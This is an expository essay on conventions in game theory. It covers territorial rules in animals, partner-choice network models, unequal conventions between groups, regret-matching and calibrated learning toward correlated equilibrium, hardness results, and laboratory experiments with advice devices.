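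A colonial spider of the species *Parawixia bistriata* that has started a web bounces it when another spider comes near. According to *Bourgeois behavior and freeloading in the colonial orb web spider Parawixia bistriata*, the intruder left without a fight in 93% of cases. This looks like the bourgeois rule, but the owner has already put work and silk into the web, so she probably has more to lose than the intruder has to gain.

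The standard example of the reverse rule is another spider, *Oecobius civitas*, which J. Wesley Burgess described in 1976. When a disturbed spider runs into another's hiding place, the occupant leaves and looks for a new one, which may belong to another spider. Jacques and Dill call this an apparent example, and few others have turned up. The wasp *Goniozus legneri*, whose females compete for caterpillars to lay their eggs on, was once thought to be one. *The elusive paradox* took account of body size and the host's value to each female, and found that outcomes depended on both and that owners generally kept their hosts.

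Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they are stronger or more motivated. Kemp and Wiklund suggest that truly arbitrary settlement may not exist in the wild at all. This doesn't refute Skyrms's argument, which is about what evolution can produce. A rule that began with a small advantage to owners could also still be a convention. But animal territories, the example theorists usually give, are weak evidence that populations settle conflicts by arbitrary cues. The most likely cases are those where little is at stake, such as a few centimetres of wall.

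### When agents choose whom to visit

All these explanations assume that the two parties meet by chance. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, by Michael Foley, Patrick Forber, Rory Smead and Christoph Riedl, models agents who choose whom to meet, and these agents usually settle on the reverse rule.

In each round every agent visits one other agent, and the two play a Hawk–Dove game. A Hawk gets 1 against a Dove and 0 against another Hawk. A Dove's payoffs vary from run to run, but in a typical case they are 0.2 against a Hawk and 0.6 against another Dove. Agents learn how to act as hosts separately from how to act as visitors, so hosting or visiting can serve as the cue. They also learn whom to visit, but hosts cannot choose their visitors.

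Each agent learns by reinforcement, as with an urn of coloured balls, but uses a numerical weight for each option instead of balls. After a meeting, she shrinks all her weights for that kind of choice by 1% and adds her payoff to the weight of the option she chose. Agents also choose at random 1% of the time.

In a population of 20, all the weights start at 1, so each agent has about a 5% chance of visiting any particular other agent. If a visitor plays Hawk and gets a payoff of 1, her weight on that host rises to 1.99 and her weights on the other 18 fall to 0.99. She then has about a 10% chance of returning to that host next time, and her chance of playing Hawk as a visitor rises from 50% to about 67%.

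Foley and colleagues ran the model for a million rounds per run, with populations from 20 to 2,000. When agents visited at random and hosts and visitors had the same payoffs, the bourgeois and reverse rules each emerged about half the time. When agents could learn whom to visit, the reverse rule was by far the most common result. It remained common even when the payoffs moderately favored the bourgeois rule, which became more frequent only when its advantage was strong.

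The reverse rule wins because visitors prefer hosts who yield. With the payoffs above, a visitor can get 1 from a yielding host by pressing, but at most 0.2 from a host who presses. The visitor's weight on the yielding host therefore grows up to five times as fast. Suppose one agent happens to yield a little more often as a host. Others come back to her, and they learn to press when they visit. Since her visitors now press, she gets 0.2 by yielding and nothing by pressing, so she learns to yield every time and becomes a hub with many visitors.

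The hub still has to visit someone herself. If she finds another host who yields, she learns to press there and then follows the full reverse rule. Random choices help the hubs find one another, and once they do, the rest of the population soon learns the same rule. Hosts who press have no such effect on others, because visitors avoid them. Without random choices, populations usually stop at a mixture in which a few hubs follow the reverse rule and everyone else presses and visits the hubs.

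The model therefore removes the symmetry between the two conventions without making ownership or visiting more valuable in itself. It also shows that agents with no beliefs about one another can reach a correlated equilibrium by trial and error while their network of contacts is still changing.

Foley and colleagues conclude that customs of hospitality, in which the host gives the guest the best seat or the first helping, may have developed in this way. They think respect for territory probably didn't start as a mere convention, since convention alone would more often have led to the opposite rule. In their view, it is common because holding a territory has a value of its own.

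This bears on David Hume's account of property, which Skyrms takes as a forerunner of his own. Hume held that the rule of stable possession comes from human convention, without any promise, and grows slowly as people discover how inconvenient it is to break it. If Smead, Forber and their colleagues are right, avoiding conflict can explain why people would want some rule, but not why the rule favours the possessor. Hume's explanation for that was that people become attached to what they have long enjoyed and can easily do without things they have never had, which corresponds to a positive δ in game B.

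It would be wrong to treat the model as a test of territorial behaviour, though.

In Foley and colleagues' model, a host who yields keeps her home and receives visitors again in the next round, whereas an animal that yields its territory has to find another. They acknowledge that their results might not hold if territories were scarce or if an agent who yielded risked losing all chance to reproduce.

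### Strength and allies

Kitcher objected that contestants in ancestral contests were usually unequal in strength, and thought the weaker animals' best response was to form alliances. In his sketch, N animals each visit k sites out of r, and Nk is greater than r, so there isn't enough for everyone. If the stronger animal always wins, the strongest get nearly everything and the weakest almost nothing.

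Two weak animals can change this by joining forces. Suppose three animals have strengths of 10, 7 and 6. The strongest beats either of the others alone, but together they have a strength of 13 and can drive it off. They then have to divide what they win, and the displaced animal has a reason to find an ally of its own. Kitcher expected alliances to grow this way until large groups controlled whole areas, with smaller alliances inside each group deciding who got what. Chimpanzees and bonobos live roughly this way.

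Alliances also affect whether ownership works as a cue. An owner may keep her site only because her friends would help her defend it, and an intruder with enough friends can ignore who came first.

Skyrms had already conceded part of this near the end of the book, where he said he would have written a longer one if he had known of a good account of how coalitions form. In his reply to his critics, he defended the bargaining game as having quite general significance for social exchange. In a later essay, *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, he treats society as a collection of games and recommends models in which strategies, social structure and the games themselves evolve together, though he describes such models as only a step closer to the real world. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* takes that step for partner choice, but its agents can't form coalitions against others.

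### Cues that never change hands

Conventions based on ownership or order of arrival give most people a turn in the better role. A person's sex or ethnicity usually doesn't change from one meeting to the next, so a convention based on either favours the same people every time.

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor studies such conventions in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). In her models, a population contains two visible types, such as men and women. People can behave differently towards each type, and they learn by copying successful members of their own. When members of different types meet, the difference can determine who does what, even if neither type is stronger, more talented or prejudiced against the other. In laboratory experiments, a meaningless colour label can have the same effect.

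Suppose that two groups of equal size play game B and everyone meets members of both groups equally often. Nothing distinguishes players within a group, so they end up with half Hawks and half Doves and an average payoff of 1.5. When members of different groups meet, one group comes to play Hawk and the other Dove, as in the model with two separate populations.

| Game B | Pressing group | Yielding group | Everyone |
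|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Group membership as the cue | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Ownership as the cue | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Group membership raises the average payoff because it prevents fights between the groups, but the yielding group does worse than it would with no cue. A member of that group may see that the other group earns more, but she can't gain by copying it alone, since pressing would get her 0 instead of 1.

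The yielding group doesn't always lose from the convention. With the usual letters for the payoffs, the difference between what people get from independent mixing and what a Dove gets from a Hawk is

(S − P)(R − S)/G.

In a conflict such as game B, a Dove does better against another Dove than against a Hawk, so R is greater than S and the yielding group would prefer mixing. When people divide up work, however, even the group that gets the worse job can gain from a convention. Suppose two people have to do two jobs, one paying 3 and the other 1, and both get nothing if they choose the same job. Without a cue, three-quarters of people try for the better job and everyone averages 0.75. With a convention, someone whose group always gets the worse job earns 1 when she meets someone from the other group, which is less than her partner's 3 but more than the 0.75 she would average without it.

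O'Connor argues that this is partly why so many societies divide work by gender. The division lets people coordinate, though which sex does a particular job may be largely an accident of history. The process that solves the coordination problem also produces lasting inequality, and people who benefit a little from the arrangement have a reason to keep to it even if others benefit much more.

The size of a group can affect which role it gets. O'Connor discusses a process in which a minority loses out only because it learns faster. Suppose 80% of a population belongs to one group and 20% to the other. If people meet at random, a minority member meets majority members four times as often as a majority member meets minority members, so she adjusts to the other group more quickly. In game A, if half of each group presses at first, yielding earns 4 and pressing earns 3.5. Both groups start to yield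 more, but the minority shifts faster. Once fewer than a third of the minority press, members of the majority do better by pressing, and the minority ends up in the Dove's role.

Fast learning doesn't always hurt. In the version of the game from *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, pressing is better than yielding when half of each group presses, so the minority learns to press before the majority does, and the majority ends up yielding.

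How long such inequality lasts depends on what the losing side can still expect if it gives way. Grafen calls a cue "divisive" if respecting it creates a class of individuals who, from some point in their lives, are always on the losing side. Suppose a territory is worth ten offspring, animals without one leave none, and each side has an equal chance in a fight that kills the loser. An animal with a one-in-ten chance of finding an empty territory can expect one offspring if it gives way and five if it fights, so it fights. Long-term ownership is divisive when empty territories are rare, and adult size is divisive for the smallest animals. A rule that favours the young gives the old no reason to avoid a fight, but a rule that favours the old is not divisive, because the young will benefit from it when they grow old.

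Sex and ethnicity are divisive in Grafen's sense if most of what people need depends on contests that those cues decide. In game B, members of the yielding group accept the convention because they earn 1 by giving way and 0 by fighting. They would no longer have a reason to give way if the other group took so much that giving way also earned 0.

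## Learning from regret

In the models so far, agents respond to a cue from outside the game, whether order of arrival, ownership or sex. Two players who keep meeting also share a record of what each has done. Learning theorists have proved that, without an outside cue, a simple kind of trial and error based on this record brings the players' long-run pattern of play to the correlated equilibria in every game with finitely many players and actions. The replicator dynamics can fail to do this, because in some games it eliminates every strategy used in a correlated equilibrium.

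### Regret matching

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes a rule called regret matching. After each round, a player looks back at every round in which she took the same action as she just did, and works out how much more another action would have earned her. The more she would have gained, the more likely she is to switch to it.

Suppose she has played t rounds, and write s(τ) for what the other player did in round τ. If she had played k every time she actually played j, her average payoff would have changed by

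D(j,k) = (1/t) Σ [u(k, s(τ)) − u(j, s(τ))],

where the sum covers only the rounds in which she played j. Her regret R(j,k) equals D(j,k) if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If j is her latest action, she switches to k in the next round with probability

R(j,k)/μ,

and otherwise plays j again. The constant μ must be large enough to leave her some chance of repeating her action. With two actions, it only has to exceed the largest difference that changing her own action can make to her payoff. That is 2 in game A.

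A player can follow the rule if she knows her own payoffs and what the other player has done, without knowing the other's payoffs or making a forecast.

In game A she can keep two running totals. Her regret for playing Hawk instead of Dove rises by 2 whenever she plays Hawk against a Hawk and falls by 1 whenever she plays Hawk against a Dove. Her regret for playing Dove instead of Hawk rises by 1 whenever she plays Dove against a Dove and falls by 2 whenever she plays Dove against a Hawk. Dividing a total by the number of rounds gives D. Here is one possible course of play with μ = 4.

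| Round | Row, column | Row's regret for her latest action | Column's regret for hers | Chance that row switches | Chance that column switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hawk, Hawk | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Dove, Dove | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | Hawk, Dove | 1/3 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 4 | Hawk, Dove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the fight in round 1, each player would have earned 2 more by yielding, so each switches with probability 2/4. Both happen to switch. In round 2 each could have had 7 instead of 6. This gain of 1 is averaged over the two rounds, and only the row player switches. In round 3 she still regrets the fight, but her success against a Dove has cancelled half of that regret, and in round 4 she cancels the rest.

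From then on neither player regrets her action, and each further round of the same play makes regret less likely, so the row player presses and the column player yields forever. In game A, if the players choose their first actions by tossing coins, they have settled permanently into one of the two pure equilibria by the third round about three times in four.

### Why regret disappears

The first step of the proof connects regret with equilibrium. Let z(j,s) be the fraction of rounds so far in which the player chose j and the other player chose s. Then

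D(j,k) = Σₛ z(j,s) [u(k,s) − u(j,s)].

This is the test for a correlated equilibrium with the signs reversed and observed frequencies in place of a mediator's probabilities. The record of play is a correlated equilibrium if nobody has any regret, and it approaches the set of correlated equilibria if everybody's regrets shrink towards zero.

It remains to show that regrets shrink. Hart and Mas-Colell begin with an idealised version of their rule, which is easiest to follow with two actions. Suppose a player in Hawk–Dove presses with a probability q that satisfies

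q R(Hawk, Dove) = (1 − q) R(Dove, Hawk).

Let g be what Dove would earn her in the coming round minus what Hawk would earn her. It depends on the other player's move, which she cannot foresee. If she presses, her total for Hawk changes by g. If she yields, her total for Dove changes by −g. When we weight these changes by her present regrets, the expected sum is

q R(Hawk, Dove) g − (1 − q) R(Dove, Hawk) g = 0,

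whatever the other player does. Now treat her two regrets as the coordinates of a point. The equation means that her expected step is at right angles to the line from the origin to that point. By Pythagoras's theorem, such steps take her away from the origin only slowly. In game A no step is longer than 2, so the expected square of her total regret grows by at most 4 per round. The total therefore grows no faster than 2√t, and the average falls at least as fast as 2/√t. After 10,000 rounds, her expected average regret is at most 0.02. The argument is an application of a theorem that the mathematician David Blackwell published in 1956.

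A player who uses regret matching ends up close to q without calculating it. After many rounds her regrets hardly change from one round to the next, because each is an average over a long history. While they stay nearly constant, she switches back and forth at nearly constant rates, and over a long enough stretch the share of rounds in which she presses settles near q. The full proof takes eleven steps and has to account for dependence between the players' moves within a stretch.

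It is essential that a player has some chance of repeating an action she regrets. Suppose that in game A each player always switched when she had any regret. After both played Hawk, both would switch to Dove, then back to Hawk, and so on forever. This pattern is not a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell give a similar example from a game of pure coordination.

The idealised rule protects a player whatever her opponent does, but regret matching protects her only if the others use it too, or at least don't react strongly to any one of her past choices. An opponent who knew she was using regret matching could keep her regrets positive.

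### A simpler rule for two actions

A player could also compare her past earnings with what she would have earned by playing each action in every round. She would then choose among the actions that would have earned her more, each with probability proportional to its advantage. This rule also drives regret to zero, but it is a weaker kind of regret, and it guarantees only that play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria.

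In the three-action game where a coin chose between B with Y and C with Z, no fixed action would have earned the row player more than following the coin, so under the simpler rule she has no regret. Under regret matching, she looks separately at the rounds in which she played C. A would have earned her 4 instead of 2 in those rounds, so she has a regret of 1, averaged over all rounds, and starts to switch to A.

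In Hawk–Dove the two kinds of regret are the same, just as the two kinds of equilibrium are. The simpler rule then makes a player press with probability

R(Dove, Hawk) / [R(Dove, Hawk) + R(Hawk, Dove)],

which is exactly the q of the idealised rule. In a two-action conflict, therefore, the cruder method brings a pair to the full correlated equilibria, and it protects each player against any opponent as well.

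The players can learn with even less information. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell study players who see only their own actions and payoffs. They don't know the payoff table, what the others are doing or even how many others there are. Such a player uses the rounds in which she played Hawk to estimate what Hawk would have earned her in other rounds, adjusting for how likely she was to choose each action at the time. If the frequencies of play settle into a pattern, that pattern is again a correlated equilibrium. These players know about as much as the agents with urns of coloured balls, so this version comes closest to the simple learners Skyrms has in mind.

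### Forecasts that come out right

An earlier way to reach correlated equilibrium relies on prediction. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, suppose that each player forecasts what the other will do and plays a best reply to her forecast. The forecasts need only be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, on 60% of the days for which she gives a 60% chance, and so on.

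Game A shows why this is enough. A player presses only when she forecasts a chance of at most 1/3 that the other will press. If her forecasts are calibrated, the other player pressed in at most a third of the rounds in which she pressed, because an average of numbers no greater than 1/3 is no greater than 1/3. So she played Hawk against Dove at least twice as often as Hawk against Hawk, which is one of the four conditions for a correlated equilibrium. The same reasoning about the rounds in which she yielded, and about the other player, gives the remaining three.

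David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated against every possible sequence of events. Foster and Vohra showed that a player who randomises her forecasts can be calibrated whatever her opponent does.

They also proved that, conversely, calibrated players in almost every game can reach any correlated equilibrium. The proof starts from a sequence of play with the right frequencies and then constructs forecasts to fit it. For the one-third device in game A, the players could repeat a three-round cycle of Hawk–Dove, Dove–Hawk, Dove–Dove. In the first round of each cycle, the row player forecasts that the other will certainly yield, and she presses. In the other two, she forecasts a 50% chance of each action, and she yields. Her forecasts are calibrated, since the other player presses in exactly half of those rounds. But if she noticed the cycle, she would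 know that the other player was about to yield in the third round of each cycle, and she would press. The result gives no reason to expect calibrated players to reach any particular one of these equilibria.

Fictitious play, a sensible-looking way of learning that George Brown proposed in 1951, can fail to reach a correlated equilibrium. Each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as the probabilities for the next round and plays the best reply. Foster and Vohra show that in a three-action game of Lloyd Shapley's, fictitious play cycles through six pairs of actions, staying longer and longer at each, and never comes near a correlated equilibrium.

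Fictitious play can also fail in Hawk–Dove. If two players of game A start with the same action and the same beliefs, they always do the same thing. Each presses whenever the other has pressed in less than a third of past rounds, so they fight a third of the time, meet as two Doves the rest of the time, and get an average payoff of 4. Each player's frequencies match the mixed Nash equilibrium, but the joint pattern isn't a correlated equilibrium. In every round, each player forecasts a chance close to 1/3 that the other will press, but whenever one presses, so does the other. This is Skyrms's curse of symmetry again, and players who use regret matching avoid it because they randomise.

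In Foster and Vohra's model, each player makes a separate forecast. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster have all the players respond to a single public forecast that is calibrated in a weaker sense. The frequencies of joint play then approach averages of Nash equilibria, as they would with a public coin. Players of game A therefore can't reach the one-third device in this way.

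### The contrast with Nash equilibrium

Regret matching works in every finite game, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no process in a large class of uncoupled processes leads to Nash equilibrium in every finite game. They call a process uncoupled if the way a player adjusts doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs, though it may depend on their actions. Regret matching, fictitious play and the replicator dynamics are all uncoupled.

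The theorem concerns continuous-time processes with no random element. Each player's mixed strategy changes at a rate that depends smoothly on everyone's current strategies and on her own payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell consider families of games in which every game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They ask for a process that reaches this equilibrium from every starting point in every game of the family, and in which small departures from it die away exponentially. No uncoupled process meets both requirements if the family contains every game close enough to certain examples.

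One of their examples has three players arranged in a circle. Each has two actions and wants to choose a different one from the next player in the circle. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each action half the time. Player 1's equilibrium probability depends on the payoffs of player 3, who is trying to differ from her. A slight change in player 3's payoffs can therefore produce a game whose only equilibrium has player 1 at 51% and the others still at 50%. A process that finds Nash equilibria must leave player 1 at rest there. Her own payoffs haven't changed, so an uncoupled process must also leave her at rest at that point in the original game, even though the point is not an equilibrium of that game. The process therefore doesn't move her back towards 50% when she alone departs from it, and the same is true of the other two players. This means that every diagonal entry is zero in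 the matrix that describes how small departures evolve. The matrix's eigenvalues then add up to zero, so they can't all have the negative real parts needed for departures to die away.

Correlated equilibrium, which involves coordination, is thus easier to reach than Nash equilibrium, which doesn't. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest half-seriously that coordination obeys a conservation law, by which it must be present in either the equilibrium concept or the adjustment process.

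The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled processes do reach Nash equilibrium in some families of games, including two-person zero-sum games and two-person potential games, where a single function gives what either player would gain by changing her action. Their later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be sure of reaching a pure Nash equilibrium if the game has one.

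Skyrms thinks this research strengthens the case for defining conventions as correlated equilibria, because players can learn these in general but can't in general learn Nash equilibria. That argument is fair for games in general but gives little reason to prefer the definition in Hawk–Dove, a potential game with two pure Nash equilibria that players find easily. Under the replicator dynamics, two separate populations reach one of them from almost any starting point, and two players who use regret matching in game A often reach one within three rounds.

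### How much this supports Skyrms

The theorem on regret matching concerns a fixed set of players who meet repeatedly, whereas Skyrms's agents are mostly strangers who meet at random. Suppose everyone in a large population plays game A and keeps a record of her own meetings. Her next opponent hasn't seen that record, so his chance of pressing doesn't depend on her past choices. If the share of Hawks she meets is steady and nobody has regrets, that share must be one third, because everybody would regret yielding if there were fewer Hawks and pressing if there were more. The population ends up where it would have been without any cue. Agents could learn a convention if they saw who arrived first and kept separate regrets for each role, but the modeller would then be supplying the cue again.

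For a fixed pair, however, the theorem answers the objection, which Skyrms accepted, that he had simply put the correlating device into his model. Hart and Mas-Colell describe the history that all the players observe as a natural coordination device. In the worked example, the players have no role, trait or outside event to go by. One happens to press while the other yields, and this accident settles what both do from then on, much as an accident can assign roles in Bhaskar's repeated games.

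But the pair reaches a plain Nash equilibrium. In game A, one player gets 7 in every round and the other gets 2. This is consistent with the theorem, because all Nash equilibria are correlated equilibria, but the players don't take turns in the better role the way people do when they follow a cue such as order of arrival.

Regret matching can never settle on an even-handed convention in game A. Suppose the frequencies approached those of the fair coin, with Hawk–Dove and Dove–Hawk each occurring half the time. Because that equilibrium is strict, neither player would have any positive regret once the frequencies were close enough to it. The players would then repeat a single pair of actions forever, which would move the frequencies away from one half. The same argument rules out the one-third device. Hart and Mas-Colell make the point for equilibria in the interior of the set of correlated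 equilibria: the frequencies either converge to a pure Nash equilibrium or repeatedly leave the set, by smaller and smaller amounts.

This makes it hard to use the theorem to explain correlated conventions. A correlated convention is a strict correlated equilibrium, and players who respond only to regret don't stay at the shared ones precisely because they are strict. Other learning rules can reach them, as Foster and Vohra's converse shows, but only with forecasts that happen to fit.

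The theorem is also about frequencies, not behaviour at any particular time. Consider a record of 1,000 rounds in which each player pressed alone in 500. The players may have followed a cue or taken turns, or one may have pressed alone for the first 500 rounds and the other for the rest. The record is a correlated equilibrium in every case, but in the last the players never shared a rule for deciding who should press. The frequencies also don't have to settle on one equilibrium, and may keep drifting through the set of correlated equilibria or along its edge. A convention in Skyrms's sense is a regularity that people are following now, so convergence of the record doesn't show that the players have one.

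### Good equilibria can be hard to find

Nothing in these rules steers players towards an equilibrium with high payoffs. In game A, the even-handed correlated equilibria give each player a payoff between 3.6 and 5.25. Skyrms says of moving to broader equilibrium concepts that "a bigger net catches better fish and worse fish", and he cites a result by Barman and Ligett as evidence that players can't count on reaching the better equilibria.

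Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, studied games with many players that can be described without listing every combination of the players' choices. In a congestion game, for example, each driver's delay depends only on how many others take the same roads. Barman and Ligett proved that it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is better than that of the worst one. This means that a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for many problems that are widely believed to have none. The same holds for full correlated equilibria.

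Their proof begins with a game in which it is already hard to tell whether any combination of actions gives the n players a total payoff of at least V. They change the payoffs so that each player gets an equal share of the total, and they give each player one extra action, opting out. A player who opts out alone gets V/n and the others get nothing. If several opt out, each of them gets a smaller amount, ε/n, and the rest get nothing.

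If everyone opts out, each player gets ε/n, and a player who switches alone gets 0, so this is a strict equilibrium. No coarse correlated equilibrium can be worse, because any player can guarantee herself ε/n by opting out. A better one exists only if the original game has a combination that reaches the target, since otherwise at least one player would do better to opt out. So anyone who could find a better equilibrium, or even tell whether one exists, could solve the original problem. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) singles out the difficulty of telling whether a better equilibrium exists as the remarkable part of the result.

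Barman and Ligett allow ε to be as small as V/n, so with 100 players the worst equilibrium may give them only 1% of the target, even though it is stable. The result covers approximate equilibria and holds even in potential games, which are usually easy to handle. It also holds if the goal is the worst-off player's payoff instead of the total.

The computational difficulty doesn't arise in a conflict between two parties. Barman and Ligett note that a computer can find the best equilibrium quickly when the number of players is constant. In game A, this only means choosing four probabilities that satisfy four simple inequalities, and the result is the equilibrium with a payoff of 5.25. Two players using regret matching miss it because each looks only at her own past payoffs. Skyrms's caution is therefore right for large societies, and it also holds for Hawk–Dove, though the theory of computation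 isn't needed to support it there.

Some large games are exceptions too. Barman and Ligett give a fast method for games in which a player's payoff depends only on her own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total output of competing firms. Their method finds an approximate correlated equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff. But it chooses everyone's actions together, as a mediator would, so it doesn't show that players who learn separately would reach such an equilibrium.

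### How many rounds it takes

Skyrms also argues that players can learn correlated equilibria faster than Nash equilibria. He cites a 2010 result by Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour that the time uncoupled players need to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. The time they need to reach a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially.

Researchers usually use swap regret to measure how learning slows down as the number of actions grows. To calculate it, a player finds the replacement for each action she has used that would have earned her the most, then adds up the gains. According to *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025), Avrim Blum and Mansour introduced the measure in 2007. They also showed how to turn any method for reducing the simpler kind of regret into one for reducing swap regret. Roughly, the player runs a separate copy of the simple method for each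 of her actions and combines their outputs using a balance condition like the one that determines q.

With N actions, methods of this kind need about N/ε² rounds to bring average swap regret down to ε, according to *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026). This is fast in Hawk–Dove, where N is 2, but infeasible in a game like poker, where an action is a complete plan for every hand and the number of plans is enormous.

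In 2023 two groups, Dagan and colleagues and Peng and Rubinstein, found methods for which the number of rounds depends far less on N, at about log N raised to a power of roughly 1/ε. This is a large improvement when N is very large and ε is moderate, but the number of rounds grows very quickly as ε shrinks. The computing time still grows as a polynomial in N, as *The Hidden Game Problem* points out. Both groups proved that no method can do much better in general. According to *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026), a player must accept either regret that grows as a polynomial in the number of actions or a number of rounds that is exponential in 1/ε. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* extends the lower bound to games in which players make a series of moves, so the special structure of these games does not avoid it.

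These limits hold whatever the other players do, but players learn much faster if they all use the same well-chosen method. The best methods are "optimistic", meaning that each player treats the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's. The forecast is good because the other players are also adjusting gradually. By 2022 researchers had optimistic methods whose total swap regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) achieves the same rate for players who don't know in advance how large the payoffs can be.

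The bounds on total regret improved again during 2026. Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, report that the bounds went from logarithmic in the number of rounds, T, to less than logarithmic, and then, in work by Mai, to a total that doesn't grow with T. A player's average regret then falls in proportion to 1/T, so she has to play twice as many rounds to halve it. At the older rate of 1/√T, she would have to play four times as many. For games with a series of moves, Pollatos and Marchesi themselves reduce total regret from the order of √T to the order of log T when they restrict the replacements a player may consider to a large but manageable class.

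The fast methods require more information than regret matching does. In each round, a player has to learn what each of her actions would have earned on average, given the probabilities with which the others were choosing. Two programs that train against each other can have this information, but a person who has just met a Hawk sees only that the other party pressed, and can't tell whether he was certain to press or had tossed a coin.

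## What people do in the laboratory

Experiments on correlated equilibrium differ widely in how much help they give subjects. In some, a computer privately advises each player what to do. In others, it shows both players a meaningless symbol or nothing. Skyrms holds that agents can reach a correlated equilibrium on their own, so only the experiments without advice test his account. The experiments with advice test whether people will stay at a correlated equilibrium once someone has pointed it out.

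### Following advice

In 2007 Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma gave people private recommendations in a version of Hawk–Dove. According to Duffy and Feltovich, a Hawk got 48 against a Dove, who got 9, while two Doves got 39 each and two Hawks got 3 each. Three times in four the computer told one player to press and the other to yield, and the rest of the time it told both to yield. A pair that always obeyed would average 31.125 each, compared with 28.5 from a public coin and 21 from independent mixing. (Duffy and Feltovich give 20.4 for mixing, which doesn't fit the payoffs.)

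People followed about 80% of the advice and earned well above what mixing would have given them. They followed it more often when their partner was a computer program that always followed its advice, even if another person collected the program's earnings. So people disregarded advice because they doubted that another person would follow theirs, not because they were concerned about the partner's payoff.

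With these payoffs, even slight doubt that others will obey gives a player told to yield a reason to press instead. If everyone obeys, she faces a Hawk with probability 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, and pressing and yielding both earn her 21. If everyone ignores one recommendation in five, the probability drops to 0.56 and pressing is better. The equilibrium isn't strict, so it wouldn't count as a correlated convention. An obedience rate of 80% is high for a device that gave people no positive reason to yield.

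Duffy and Feltovich used strict equilibria. Their 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Pittsburgh, played 40 rounds against changing partners, 20 with private advice and 20 without. A Hawk earned 9 against a Dove, who earned 3. Two Doves earned 7 each, and two Hawks earned nothing. The instructions explained how the computer drew its advice but never suggested following it.

Each subject saw one of four devices: the one-third device, the fair coin, a "bad" device, or a "very good" device. One time in five, the bad device told both players to press; otherwise it told one to press and the other to yield. Eight times in ten, the very good device told both to yield. It would pay the most if everyone obeyed, but it isn't an equilibrium, because a player told to yield would do better by pressing.

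| Device | Payoff if all obey | Advice followed | Expected from mixing | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third device | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Fair coin | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
| No advice | – | – | – | 5.39 |

The fourth column shows how often people would have matched the advice by chance if they had ignored it and mixed independently. People matched the very good device's advice hardly more often than that, so they weren't simply doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. The differences in payoff between devices, shown in the last column, are not statistically significant.

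Surprisingly, people were much less willing to follow the bad device than the one-third device. Someone who expected everyone else to obey would have lost more by disobeying the bad device, 1.4 points a round compared with 1.0. But so many people ignored it that, as Duffy and Feltovich found, those who obeyed earned no more than those who didn't.

The bad equilibrium is strict, but these subjects didn't start there and had 20 rounds to reach it. They made progress only with devices that offered a higher expected payoff than playing without advice. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that the correlated equilibria we can expect to see are mostly those that improve on the Nash equilibria. Their experiment doesn't test the prediction that cue-followers take over game A even though everyone ends up with less, because in their game a coin raises payoffs from 5.4 to 6.

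Participants also did not have to work out what the advice meant, because the actions were called X and Y and the computer recommended X or Y. Their obedience to good advice therefore does little to explain how a population could come to use a cue that means nothing at first.

People can also produce correlation by talking. Skyrms, like Duffy and Feltovich, describes a 1998 experiment by Diego Moreno and John Wooders in which three people each choose heads or tails. Players 1 and 2 each get 1 if all three match and lose 1 otherwise. Player 3 wants to prevent a match. If players 1 and 2 toss separate coins, all three match a quarter of the time and the two average −0.5. If they privately agree on a shared toss, all three match half the time and they average 0. When players 1 and 2 could exchange messages before playing, they made highly correlated choices. This is good evidence for correlated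 equilibrium, but the agents in Skyrms's models can't send each other messages.

### An offer to commit

In 2020 Konstantinos Georgalos, Indrajit Ray and Sonali SenGupta tested a coarse correlated equilibrium by letting people commit to a device before seeing its recommendation. They used the three-action game whose only correlated equilibrium, A with X, pays each player 3. The device picked A with X, B with Y or C with Z, each a third of the time, for an average payoff of 3 1/3.

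A computer played for anyone who committed, so they couldn't back out after an unlucky draw. Skyrms reports that a large majority still chose for themselves and played the Nash equilibrium. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) report in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* that even fewer players committed as the experiment went on.

The risk of committing alone explains this better than the strains of commitment, which can't explain it directly because the computer left no opportunity to defect. Suppose the row player commits and her partner sticks to X, as those who chose for themselves usually did. She then averages 1 2/3, but would have got 3 by playing A. If her partner commits too, she averages 3 1/3, compared with 2 2/3 from always playing A. So committing is worthwhile only if she thinks her partner is more than two-thirds likely to commit.

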